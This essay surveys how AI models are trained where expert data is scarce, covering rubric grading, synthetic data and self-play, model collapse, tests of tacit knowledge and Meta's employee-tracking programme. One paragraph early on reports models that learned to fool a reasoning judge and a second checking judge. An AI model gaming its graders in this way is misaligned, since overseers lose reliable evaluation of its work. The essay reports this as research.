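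The main argument for keeping experts is that they are needed to decide what the criteria should be. *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people and found that the models missed implicit rules that experts prioritized. The best method recovered 54% of the human criteria, probably because it started from general criteria that people had selected. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that models without special training could not reproduce the detailed clinical criteria in physicians' rubrics, but did better when given rubrics for similar questions. Matching human criteria is an imperfect test, since a different rubric might train a model equally well.

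Using more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. They also describe models that learned to fool a judge trained to reason before marking, and whose answers then fooled a separate judge meant to check the results. Much of the case for automatic grading therefore relies on agreement among language models, which is weaker evidence than agreement with experts.

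In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a judge using model-written criteria at first preferred a model's scientific writing to experts'. After another model revised the criteria several times using examples of both, the judge preferred the experts' writing, including on papers it had not seen. Nobody had to explain what made the expert writing better, but the revisions still depended on having examples of it. As a side effect, the revised criteria also rewarded writing every section like a miniature paper.

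For the insurer, this suggests that lawyers could supply their old memos as reference answers instead of writing a rubric for every question. They would still have to check some of the grading. Egashira and colleagues tried switching to the accurate grader at regular intervals. Using it every tenth step made up for most of the harm from errors that had only stalled learning, but preventing a collapse required it every second step. Their runs had 500 steps with 256 rollouts each. If a lawyer did the accurate grading and took ten minutes per rollout, the first schedule would take about 2,100 hours and the second about 10,700. Choosing what to check may reduce these hours. Gupta and Joshi studied models that graded themselves by majority vote. They report that correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse when they targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at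 random.

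## Experiments with synthetic data, simulation and self-play

Lawyers are expensive graders because every rollout they check takes some of their time. In a few domains, developers need no human graders because a program supplies both the tasks and the grades, so only compute limits how much a model can practice. Synthetic data consists of tasks and examples that come from a model or program rather than from records of the world. If developers could produce good synthetic insurance claims, the insurer's closed files would matter much less.

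### Why AlphaZero needed no human games

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go through self-play, a form of training in which a model generates its own opponents or problems. Go was a good test of whether a machine needs human examples. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn it. DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, began with databases of earlier games, while AlphaZero began with random moves and knew only the rules.

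Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training loop that works like this:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability p. It also estimates the result of the game, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. The program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. This search produces a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because the program has looked ahead.
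3. The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

For each position, training tries to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

where the sum is over the possible moves a. (The full formula also has a term that discourages very large numbers inside the network.) Neither part needs a human game. The result comes from the rules, and the better move probabilities come from spending compute on search.

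The rules of chess are both a perfect environment and a perfect grader, because they determine what every move leads to and who has won. Self-play adds an opponent as strong as the model itself. Unless the game is a draw, one side wins, so the model can learn from the result even when both sides play terribly. A claims model that fails all eight rollouts on a difficult claim has no successful attempt to learn from.

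The team used 5,000 chips to produce training data by playing games and 64 newer chips to train the network. Training used about 2.9 billion positions for each type of game.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported the final results for AlphaZero, which overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also beat the shogi champion program, Elmo, in 91.2% of games. During training, it discovered the most common human chess openings on its own. Self-play can therefore produce skills that experts find hard to put into words, without anyone recording the experts.

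The 2018 team suggests that the method could potentially master any game of perfect information, where the players can see everything relevant. Insurance claims differ from such games because the handler can't see inside the wall, no rulebook determines how a customer will answer a letter, and the file may close without anyone learning whether the decision was right.

### A model that sets its own coding problems

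Programming has something close to the rules of chess, since running a short program shows exactly what it does. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this to let a language model set its own problems. The model writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two.

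If the program doubles a number and adds one, an input of 3 gives 7. In one kind of problem, the model gets the program and the 3 and has to predict the 7. In another, it gets the program and the 7 and has to find an input that works. In the hardest kind, it gets a description and a few pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write a program that also fits some hidden pairs. The computer can check every answer by running code. It also discards programs that crash, use certain risky functions, or give a different output when run again.

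The same model sets the problems and solves them, with a separate reward for each role. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting a problem is

1 − r, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

If the model attempts each problem eight times, a problem it solves once earns a reward of 0.875 and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. This pushes the model towards problems it can only just solve.

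The only example Zhao and colleagues provided was a program that returns its input unchanged. But the "zero" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

The table compares one model before and after this training with models of the same size that other teams trained on curated problems.

| Model | Curated problems used in RL | Average code score | Average maths score |
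|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | 0 | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| The same model trained on coding problems | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths and science problems | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 |

The model gained 5.0 points on code and 15.2 on maths, although it had never practised a maths problem during this training. Zhao and colleagues compare the maths gain with an average of 0.65 points for six models trained on curated coding problems. This comparison is too favourable to Absolute Zero, because four of the six started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 on maths and had less room to improve. The other two started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still less than a third of its gain.

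These gains depended on the model. In Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the average of the code and maths scores rose by about 6, 10 and 13 points. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3 points, and its maths score rose from 3.4 to 6.8. If the pattern holds for larger models, extra compute makes self-set problems more useful as well as more plentiful. However, all the outside tests were of code or maths, so the experiment does not show whether such practice would help with a legal memo or an insurance claim.

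Learning to set better problems contributed little. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter general model to solve problems but not to set them, its overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Showing the model its earlier problems and asking for different ones mattered more. Without these examples, the score fell to 43.8, perhaps because the problems became less varied.

### Synthetic problems against real ones

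In Absolute Zero, the model's own abilities limit which problems it can set. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* used a much larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, as a teacher. The teacher writes a problem inspired by a fragment of code, a student attempts it 32 times, and the teacher then makes it harder or easier depending on how the student did. Six rounds of this produced about four times as many usable problems as generating the same number of problems independently. The answers come from running the code, so the teacher does not need to get them right.

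The team's first finding was that increasing the number of real coding-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 improved a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters far less than the threefold increase might suggest. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the original 25,000 mostly gave better code scores than using all 81,000 real ones.

A model trained only on synthetic problems could also match the code scores of one trained on real data. But the synthetic set contained too many easy problems. Much of the improvement came on easy questions, and performance on medium ones fell.

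One experiment compared training on 20,000 synthetic problems of a single kind, writing a program from examples, with training on 5,000 problems of each of four kinds. The other three kinds were predicting outputs, finding inputs, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test. The model trained on four kinds did better on maths and did not overfit to easy coding questions, as the single-kind model had. It was slightly less likely to solve a coding problem on the first attempt, but more likely to solve it within ten attempts. On the ten-attempt measure, it also matched or beat the model trained on 25,000 real problems.

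For code, compute can substitute for additional real problems, at least at this scale. Random fragments of public code worked about as well as contest problems as starting material for the teacher. But the teacher had already learned from human code what a reasonable programming problem looks like, and the computer had the answer to every problem it posed.

### Software environments built by models

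Training a model for office work requires more than a way to run code, because the model has to find a booking, change a record or ask a customer for a missing date, and each action must have believable consequences. Developers can train on live services, but these are slow and expensive to use at scale. They can use a language model to simulate the software, but it may invent things. Or they can have a model write working software with its own database, as in *EnvFactory*.

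EnvFactory divides this work between three agents, which are language models that can use tools. One searches the web for the documentation of real services and designs an environment from it. Another writes the database and the code. The third tests the result and reports errors until everything works. Each environment takes about three minutes of GPU time, and 93% of attempts succeed. The team built 85 environments with 842 tools in total, for areas such as finance, travel and office work. Other models then invented users, wrote their requests and produced reference solutions. A further step made the requests vaguer, because real customers rarely list everything they want in order.

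The team compared its environments with two larger sets, EnvScaler and AWM. The scores are averages over four tests of tool use.

| Training set | Environments | Training examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

AWM, the set with the most environments, helped least, and the larger model did slightly worse with it than with no extra training. The EnvFactory paper attributes its advantage partly to starting from real documentation, whereas AWM starts from abstract scenarios. But EnvFactory's models had also imitated worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, and AWM's had not. Without that step, EnvFactory's 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% on a test of longer conversations, compared with 42.3%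 for AWM and 49.0% for the full EnvFactory training. Most of the difference therefore came from imitation. Even without imitation, EnvFactory's 85 environments worked at least as well as AWM's 526, which is better evidence of diminishing returns than the paper's own comparison of 50, 75 and 85 environments.

One of the four tests, MCP-Atlas, uses real servers, so it gives some idea of how well practice in invented software carries over to real software. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model completed 40 of the 291 tasks, up from 15, but it still failed 86% of them.

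Results also varied between industries. In a customer-service test, the same model's score rose from 32% to 44% on airline tasks but fell from 22% to 13% on telecoms. EnvFactory's seven areas included travel but not telecoms. However, the retail score hardly changed even though retail was close to another of the areas, so the choice of areas can't fully explain the differences.

EnvFactory's tests show that the software does what its design requires, but not that any real company works that way. Suppose an insurer requires a second signature on payments above £5,000, but states this only in an internal memo. An AI-generated copy of its claims system could pass every test and still let the model being trained pay £8,000 without one. The model would repeat the mistake thousands of times without being penalised.

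### When models learn from other models' output

Mistakes can also build up when each model is trained on the output of the one before. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety *model collapse*, a problem that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2024. Rare cases are likely to disappear first because a finite sample of a model's output may not include them.

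Imagine that an insurer has 10,000 claim files, one of which is a staged leak. A model learns the frequency of every kind of claim perfectly and generates 10,000 new files, which replace the originals. Each new file has a one in 10,000 chance of being a staged leak, so the chance that none of them is one is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If each new model trains only on the previous one's files, and one model's files contain no staged leaks, the next model has none to learn from and they never come back. The chance that staged leaks have disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten, even though every model in the chain learns perfectly. Real models also make errors, which later models can copy.

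The usual reply to the warning that synthetic data must ruin models is that developers should add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. If the original 10,000 files stay in every training set, the staged leak can't disappear. This is a good reply, and the coding experiment is consistent with it, since real and synthetic problems together did better than real ones alone. But that experiment involved only one round of generation, so it didn't test what happens after ten. Keeping the real files also doesn't add information. The insurer still has only one real example of a staged leak, and a thousand variations on it will repeat whatever was peculiar about that case.

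A reliable checker provides a different kind of protection. In Absolute Zero, the model learns repeatedly from its own output, but a computer checks its answers by running code, so wrong answers earn no reward. The checker can't keep the problems varied or relevant.

Developers have since tried self-play without running code. *LongZero* (2026), which applies the idea to long documents, describes several such systems, including R-Zero. In R-Zero, one model sets problems and another solves them, and both improve. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero's improvement levels off, while a later system, PasoDoble, keeps improving beyond that point. PasoDoble bases its problems on text of the kind that models learn from before RL. This suggests that information from outside the self-play loop helps, although the two systems differ in other ways.

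### Simulated roads and robots

Engineers understand the physics that affects robots and cars well enough to simulate it. A simulated robot can fall over a million times, and a simulated car can crash, without damaging any hardware. But a skill learned in simulation may fail in the real world, a problem roboticists call the simulation-to-reality gap. People can also demonstrate a task to a robot, but that takes their time.

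Even a small error in the physics can matter. Ignoring reaction time, a car needs a distance of

d = v² / 2μg

to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the grip between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, it stops in about 12 metres if μ is 0.8. A program trained in a simulator with that value might learn to brake 13 metres before an obstacle. On a real road where μ is 0.6, the car would need over 16 metres, and it would hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h. More practice in the same simulator would only make the program more precise about the wrong distance.

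Developers often deal with this through *domain randomisation*, changing the simulator's settings from one attempt to the next. If μ varies between 0.4 and 0.9, the program has to brake about 25 metres ahead every time or learn to estimate the grip from how the car responds. The developer no longer needs to know the exact value, only a range that includes it. But on ice, with a μ of 0.1, the car needs 98 metres to stop, and a program that was never trained on such a surface may brake too late. The method also can't prepare the program for something the developer forgot to simulate, such as a loose load in the boot.

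Other road users are harder to describe with equations. Developers can instead train a simulator on recordings of real driving to predict what the car's cameras will show next and how other drivers will react. Such a learned simulator can produce many variations on familiar traffic, but how well it simulates unusual events is limited by the recordings and its other training data. The AI weather models trained without strong tropical storms had the same weakness, since they are in effect learned simulators of the atmosphere.

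Simulated miles can't simply count towards the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for self-driving cars. A developer could run that many miles in a simulator without a death, but this would only show that the car is safe on simulated roads. The developer would still have to check how realistic those roads are by comparing them with real ones, and could make the fewest comparisons for the rarest and most dangerous events.

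### Where the information comes from

In all these cases, synthetic practice works when the generator or checker already contains correct information about the domain. AlphaZero had the rules of chess, Absolute Zero had a computer that runs Python, EnvFactory had real documentation, and driving simulators have physics and recordings. None of these sources had to contain the skill the model learned. The rules of chess fit on a page and include no advice on strategy, but they determine which strategies win, and AlphaZero used compute to find them.

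Absolute Zero's maths gains appear to be a counterexample, because neither the self-set problems nor the Python checker contained anything about competition maths. The earlier finding that Qwen's maths scores can rise even with random rewards is more extreme, because those rewards contain no information. In both cases, the model probably already knew the maths from its earlier training and learned to use it more reliably. Llama's much smaller maths gain fits this explanation. The condition should therefore also allow for correct information that is already in the model. None of these experiments shows a model gaining facts about the world that weren't already in the problems, the feedback or the model itself.

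Insurance claims can be simulated, though less faithfully than chess. A developer can have a program choose whether an imaginary pipe burst or leaked slowly, then have a model generate a matching invoice and photographs. The program chose the cause, so no one has to label the correct answer. The model being trained must infer the cause from the evidence, much as it might be asked to infer a program's input from its output. The main weakness is that the generated evidence may not look like evidence from a real kitchen.

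Suppose that bursts and slow leaks are equally common, and that limescale shows up in 10% of bursts. The generator puts limescale in 90% of slow leaks, but in real kitchens it appears in only 60%. In the synthetic claims, a pipe without limescale has burst 90% of the time, and the model learns this correctly. In real claims, the figure is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%

The model will therefore be wrong about 31% of these pipes, although it predicts an error rate of 10%. Ten million more synthetic claims from the same generator would not change this. The developer could instead inspect 100 real slow leaks to find out, to within about ten percentage points, how often limescale appears, then correct the generator and produce as many claims as it liked.

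In this example, synthetic data greatly reduces the number of real files the insurer needs, but the insurer still needs some. This supports the price claim. The price may fall as models get larger, because a larger model may already be able to estimate how often slow leaks leave limescale.

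## Tests of how much unwritten expertise models have learned

A model can estimate how often slow leaks leave limescale only if its training data includes what plumbers know about it, and many plumbers have never written this down. Researchers can test how much of this kind of knowledge written records or models contain by giving people only the written record, or only a model's help, and seeing whether they can do the job.

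### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories tried to copy it. Success was easy to judge because a laser either works or doesn't. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried. Laboratories learned from others that already had one, through visits, phone calls or staff moving between them, and one visit was often not enough. Even the laboratories with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one British group could not manage. But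 another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins says people who worked from the papers missed that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode and built one like it. People with only a circuit diagram, which doesn't show how far apart the parts are, put the heavy capacitor on the bench and so made the wire too long.

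The study shows that the instructions available at the time were not good enough, but it doesn't show that no instructions could be. Scientists wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority, and some held details back from rivals. One told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that used it began by phoning its authors to check the measurements. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a study of a Russian measurement that proved hard to repeat, suggests that a small addition to experimental reports could help others reproduce results.

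A language model trained on the laser papers of 1971 would also have been stuck, and more compute would not have enabled it to work out the length of the wire. But this limit is fragile, because one labelled photograph might have been enough to show the length.

### What a support tool learned from the best agents

Customer support by chat leaves a much better record than laser building, because the software stores every word. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a tool that reads an agent's chat with a customer and suggests replies or links to the company's technical documents. The agent can ignore the suggestions. An AI company had trained the tool on a large set of past conversations, labelled with results such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and with whether the employer considered the agent a top performer.

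The employer, a large American software company, introduced the tool mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in output between agents who had just received the tool and agents who did not yet have it. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but gains were similar in a pilot that gave the tool to 22 randomly chosen agents.

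Across 5,172 agents and 3 million chats, access to the AI tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, and less experienced and less skilled agents gained roughly 30% overall. Agents who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents who had over six months' experience but no tool. The most skilled agents solved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly.

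One would expect this if the tool spreads the habits of the best agents, who have little to gain from their own advice. After the tool arrived, the less skilled agents also changed their wording more than the skilled ones did, and the two groups' messages became more alike. That alone is weak evidence, because people who accept suggestions from the same tool will sound alike whatever it has learned. Stronger evidence comes from outages, which showed that agents had learned something they could use without the tool. When it made no suggestions, agents who had used it still did better than before they had it, especially if they had followed its advice closely.

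It is less clear how much of what they learned was skill in diagnosing problems. On average, agents solved more problems per hour almost entirely because they handled about 15% more chats per hour. The share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change small enough to be chance. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, likewise found that AI improved the interaction with customers without solving more of their problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. Both tools may have been better at passing on what to say, and how quickly, than how to find the fault. But the less skilled agents in the American study improved in quality as well as speed.

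The tool needed a large archive of conversations with known outcomes to learn even this much. It made no suggestion when it had too few examples of a problem. In the published version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond report that the gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but the tool still had enough data to learn from. Pooling the experience of thousands of agents therefore helps with rare problems as long as the data includes enough examples of them.

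The archive could also get worse with use. Top agents followed the suggestions more over time, although doing so slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if these agents stop working out their own answers, later versions of the tool may be less able to solve new problems.

### Two tests of laboratory skill

In biology laboratories, too, newcomers traditionally learn by working beside someone experienced. The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether models have learned what that person knows.

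The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of difficult questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. *Time* reported that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models and found that o3 also did about twice as well as the experts on the questions that need no images. The best score on those questions more than quadrupled from models released in late 2022 to those released in April 2025.

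Answers to such questions draw on bench experience, so the scores suggest that models have learned a good deal of what people pick up there. But because someone had to write down each question and answer, the test can cover only the expertise that experts can state when asked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test on a newer model, similarly describes it as a measure of practical knowledge and not of the ability to carry out a whole project.

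In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what people could do with a model's help. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from three companies. Nobody taught either group the tasks, and the staff who scored the results did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks, the first of which was keeping a cell culture alive and growing.

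| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: success rate the team assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture alone: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

With so few successes, the main result is very uncertain. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with models could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher success rate. A trial would need over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

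On less strict measures, people with access to models tended to do better. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

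Both studies can be right because in the written test an expert has already noticed what went wrong, decided which details are relevant and described them in the correct terms. A novice has to do all of that, recognise when the model's answer is wrong, and then carry out the advice by hand. Similarly, a model might answer a plumber's written question about a leak better than most plumbers would, but be little use to a homeowner who doesn't know which joint to photograph. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues think people may learn techniques such as keeping equipment sterile better by watching someone than by reading.

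A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the failures. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials and got genetic sequences wrong, which are errors in written knowledge and calculation. Better models could make fewer of these errors without learning anything about manual technique or visual judgment. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed cell culture, even though the team had expected it to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor.

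The trial is also an imperfect guide to automation because it measured novices using mid-2025 models. A model that handles insurance claims would read the file itself, without a novice, and would need no manual skill, but it would still have to notice which detail matters.

### Office work with the instructions left out

Tests of office work usually remove part of that difficulty as well. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or slides, that takes a professional about seven hours. On a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of them. In the team's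 later results, the best model reached about 74%.

GDPval gives the model the relevant files and a precise description of the task. In one example, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model must draw a stage plan for a touring band. The request states where each musician stands, that the drummer sings and wants to hear both vocalists, and that the bass player also plays the accordion. A technician would know all this from working with the band. The expert who wrote the request turned this unwritten knowledge into instructions, and drawing the plan might be the easy part. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people.

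They also tested GPT-5 with requests cut to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. It did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is direct evidence that full instructions make a model look more capable, but the experiment covers only one model, which is now old. Some of the drop may also reflect formatting preferences that nobody could have guessed. A professional given the short request might have done worse too, although at work she could have asked her client what they wanted.

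An expert also has to judge whether the model's finished work is usable. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professionals. But when Patwardhan and colleagues counted 109 minutes for an expert to review each piece, plus the time to redo the task when the model's work was worse, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything.

Current scores are much higher, but they are harder to compare with people. Artificial Analysis has models do the GDPval tasks and compares their results in pairs to produce Elo ratings, as used in chess. On its late-2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856. Each rating is uncertain by about 25 points, so the three are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points as the reference for the scale. Opus 5.5's 266-point lead means that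 graders should prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time, but it does not show how often they would prefer it to a professional's. The models also still receive the detailed requests.

Other tests require a model to find more of the context itself. In τ³-Banking, which Artificial Analysis also runs, a model handles a bank's customer support by searching a large, disorganised collection of documents. This is more like real work, but the information is still written down. FrontierCode comes closer to testing unwritten standards, because it grades changes to real software projects on whether a maintainer would accept them, and maintainers may reject working code for reasons that aren't in any guideline.

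A fuller test of missing context would give the same short request to a model, a professional from another firm and a colleague of the person who wrote it. If the task depended on a rule known only inside the firm, such as the insurer's requirement for a second signature on large payments, the colleague would get it right, but the model and even an experienced outsider would probably fail. A model could learn such a rule only from the firm's people or records. If the outsider succeeded where the model failed, the missing knowledge would be common in the trade, and a larger model or examples from other insurers might supply it.

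## Case reports on recording how work is done

A model can learn an unwritten rule about second signatures from an insurer's records only if they describe the work in enough detail to reveal the rule. Firms can record work in several ways, and each leaves out something different.

### What each kind of recording leaves out

*Process mining* is the cheapest method because it uses logs that business software already keeps. Wil van der Aalst, a Dutch computer scientist, developed much of it from the late 1990s onwards. Each line of a log gives a case, a step and a time, such as "claim 4127, inspection ordered, 10:42". A program groups the lines by claim, counts how often each step directly follows another, and draws a map of the routes that claims take. If payments above £5,000 always have two approvals and smaller ones have one, the log will show the rule even if nobody has written it down.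 But the log doesn't record why a handler sent an inspector to one kitchen and not to another. It also omits phone calls and anything the handler does in a program that keeps no log.

*Screen recording* captures the screen and usually clicks and keystrokes. It might show that the handler enlarged the third photograph and looked up the plumber's name before she ordered the inspection. A model can imitate this sequence, but the recording doesn't show what she saw in the photograph or whether looking up the plumber affected her decision.

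In a *narrated demonstration*, she explains her reasons as she works. If she mentions a tide mark on the cupboard, the developer can add it to a rubric. Narration takes up an expert's time, and people's explanations can be wrong. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to prefer the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings. None of them mentioned the stockings' position when asked why they chose as they did. Later research by Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon suggests that people are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they explain it afterwards.

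For manual work, developers can use *teleoperation*, in which a person controls a robot remotely while it records its own movements and camera images. The data describe movements the robot can make, but still leave out force unless the robot has force sensors. Each hour of data takes an hour of both an operator's and a robot's time.

### Inferring actions from video

The internet has plenty of video of people using software, but almost none of it comes with a record of what they pressed. OpenAI found a way around this in *Video PreTraining* (2022), which used the game Minecraft:

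1. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the video, their keystrokes and their mouse movements.
2. The team used these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which looks at the video before and after a given moment and estimates what the player did.
3. That model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the actions it inferred.
4. The team trained a second model on the labelled video to predict a player's next action from the past alone.

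For a video with frames o₁, …, o_T and action aₜ at time t, the first model estimates P(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T) and the second estimates P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ). The first task is much easier because the input includes the frames that come after the action. If a menu opens, the player must have pressed the key for it. The second model has to learn when to open the menu, which takes far more examples. In this way, each labelled hour made about 35 unlabelled hours usable.

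After this training, the model learned through RL to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. RL without the videos earned almost no reward. The recordings therefore made success likely enough for RL to work, as demonstrations did in the earlier rollout calculation.

*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) applied a similar method to office software, extracting about 1.5 million actions from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. A model trained on these actions before fine-tuning completed 15.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of short desktop tasks, compared with 9.3% for one that was only fine-tuned. In 2026 the company Standard Intelligence announced a much larger version, which used 40,000 labelled hours to make 11 million hours of screen video usable for training. It showed its model building a gear in Blender, a 3D design program, but a demonstration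 of one model can't show how much of the skill came from the videos.

Some actions are hard for such a model to infer because they change little on the screen. When a handler copies a claim number, for example, nothing changes until she pastes it somewhere.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

An employer can install software that records clicks directly, rather than inferring them from video. In April 2026, Meta began using such software on the work computers of its US employees and contract workers. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots to show what these actions referred to. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, which draws on reporting by Reuters, the software ran only in approved programs and websites, such as Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code.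 Staff did not have to narrate anything. They would help the models "simply by doing their daily work", according to a memo quoted in TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’*.

Meta said it tracked workers because AI models were good at coding but still poor at using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts and at moving between windows. A spokesperson quoted in Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* argued that models need real examples of how people use computers, and promised that Meta would not use the data for anything other than training models. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told employees that they could not opt out of the tracking on their work laptops.

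Many employees objected. Some feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Others feared that they were training their replacements, while Meta was preparing to lay off about a tenth of its workforce. By early June, a petition against the programme had over 1,500 signatures. Citing a memo seen by the BBC, Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that Meta then allowed staff to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or to request an exemption. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures, and the organisers still demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

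On 18 June, a worker discovered that other staff could open the recorded data. Outlook Business reports that Meta's first attempt at a fix failed. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes an internal security notice that listed 45,000 database tables as exposed, including private conversations and performance information. Meta suspended the programme while it investigated, and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth later blamed a researcher who had put a processed version of the data in the wrong place. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if Meta brought it back. Meta seems not to have restarted it by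 early October.

Accounts conflict on what Meta gained from the data. According to a Business Insider report relayed by NDTV, a manager said in July that Meta had not used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth told a staff meeting the same month that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if, for example, Meta had tested the data on smaller models, but the company has not explained what it did.

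In an interview filmed in late June, Bosworth had also said that the programme was collecting too much of the same thing. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports that he thinks variety matters far more than volume, and he gave this as the reason for letting more employees opt out. The petition is at least as plausible a reason. Bosworth also described a pause with no time limit, whereas the memo said 30 minutes.

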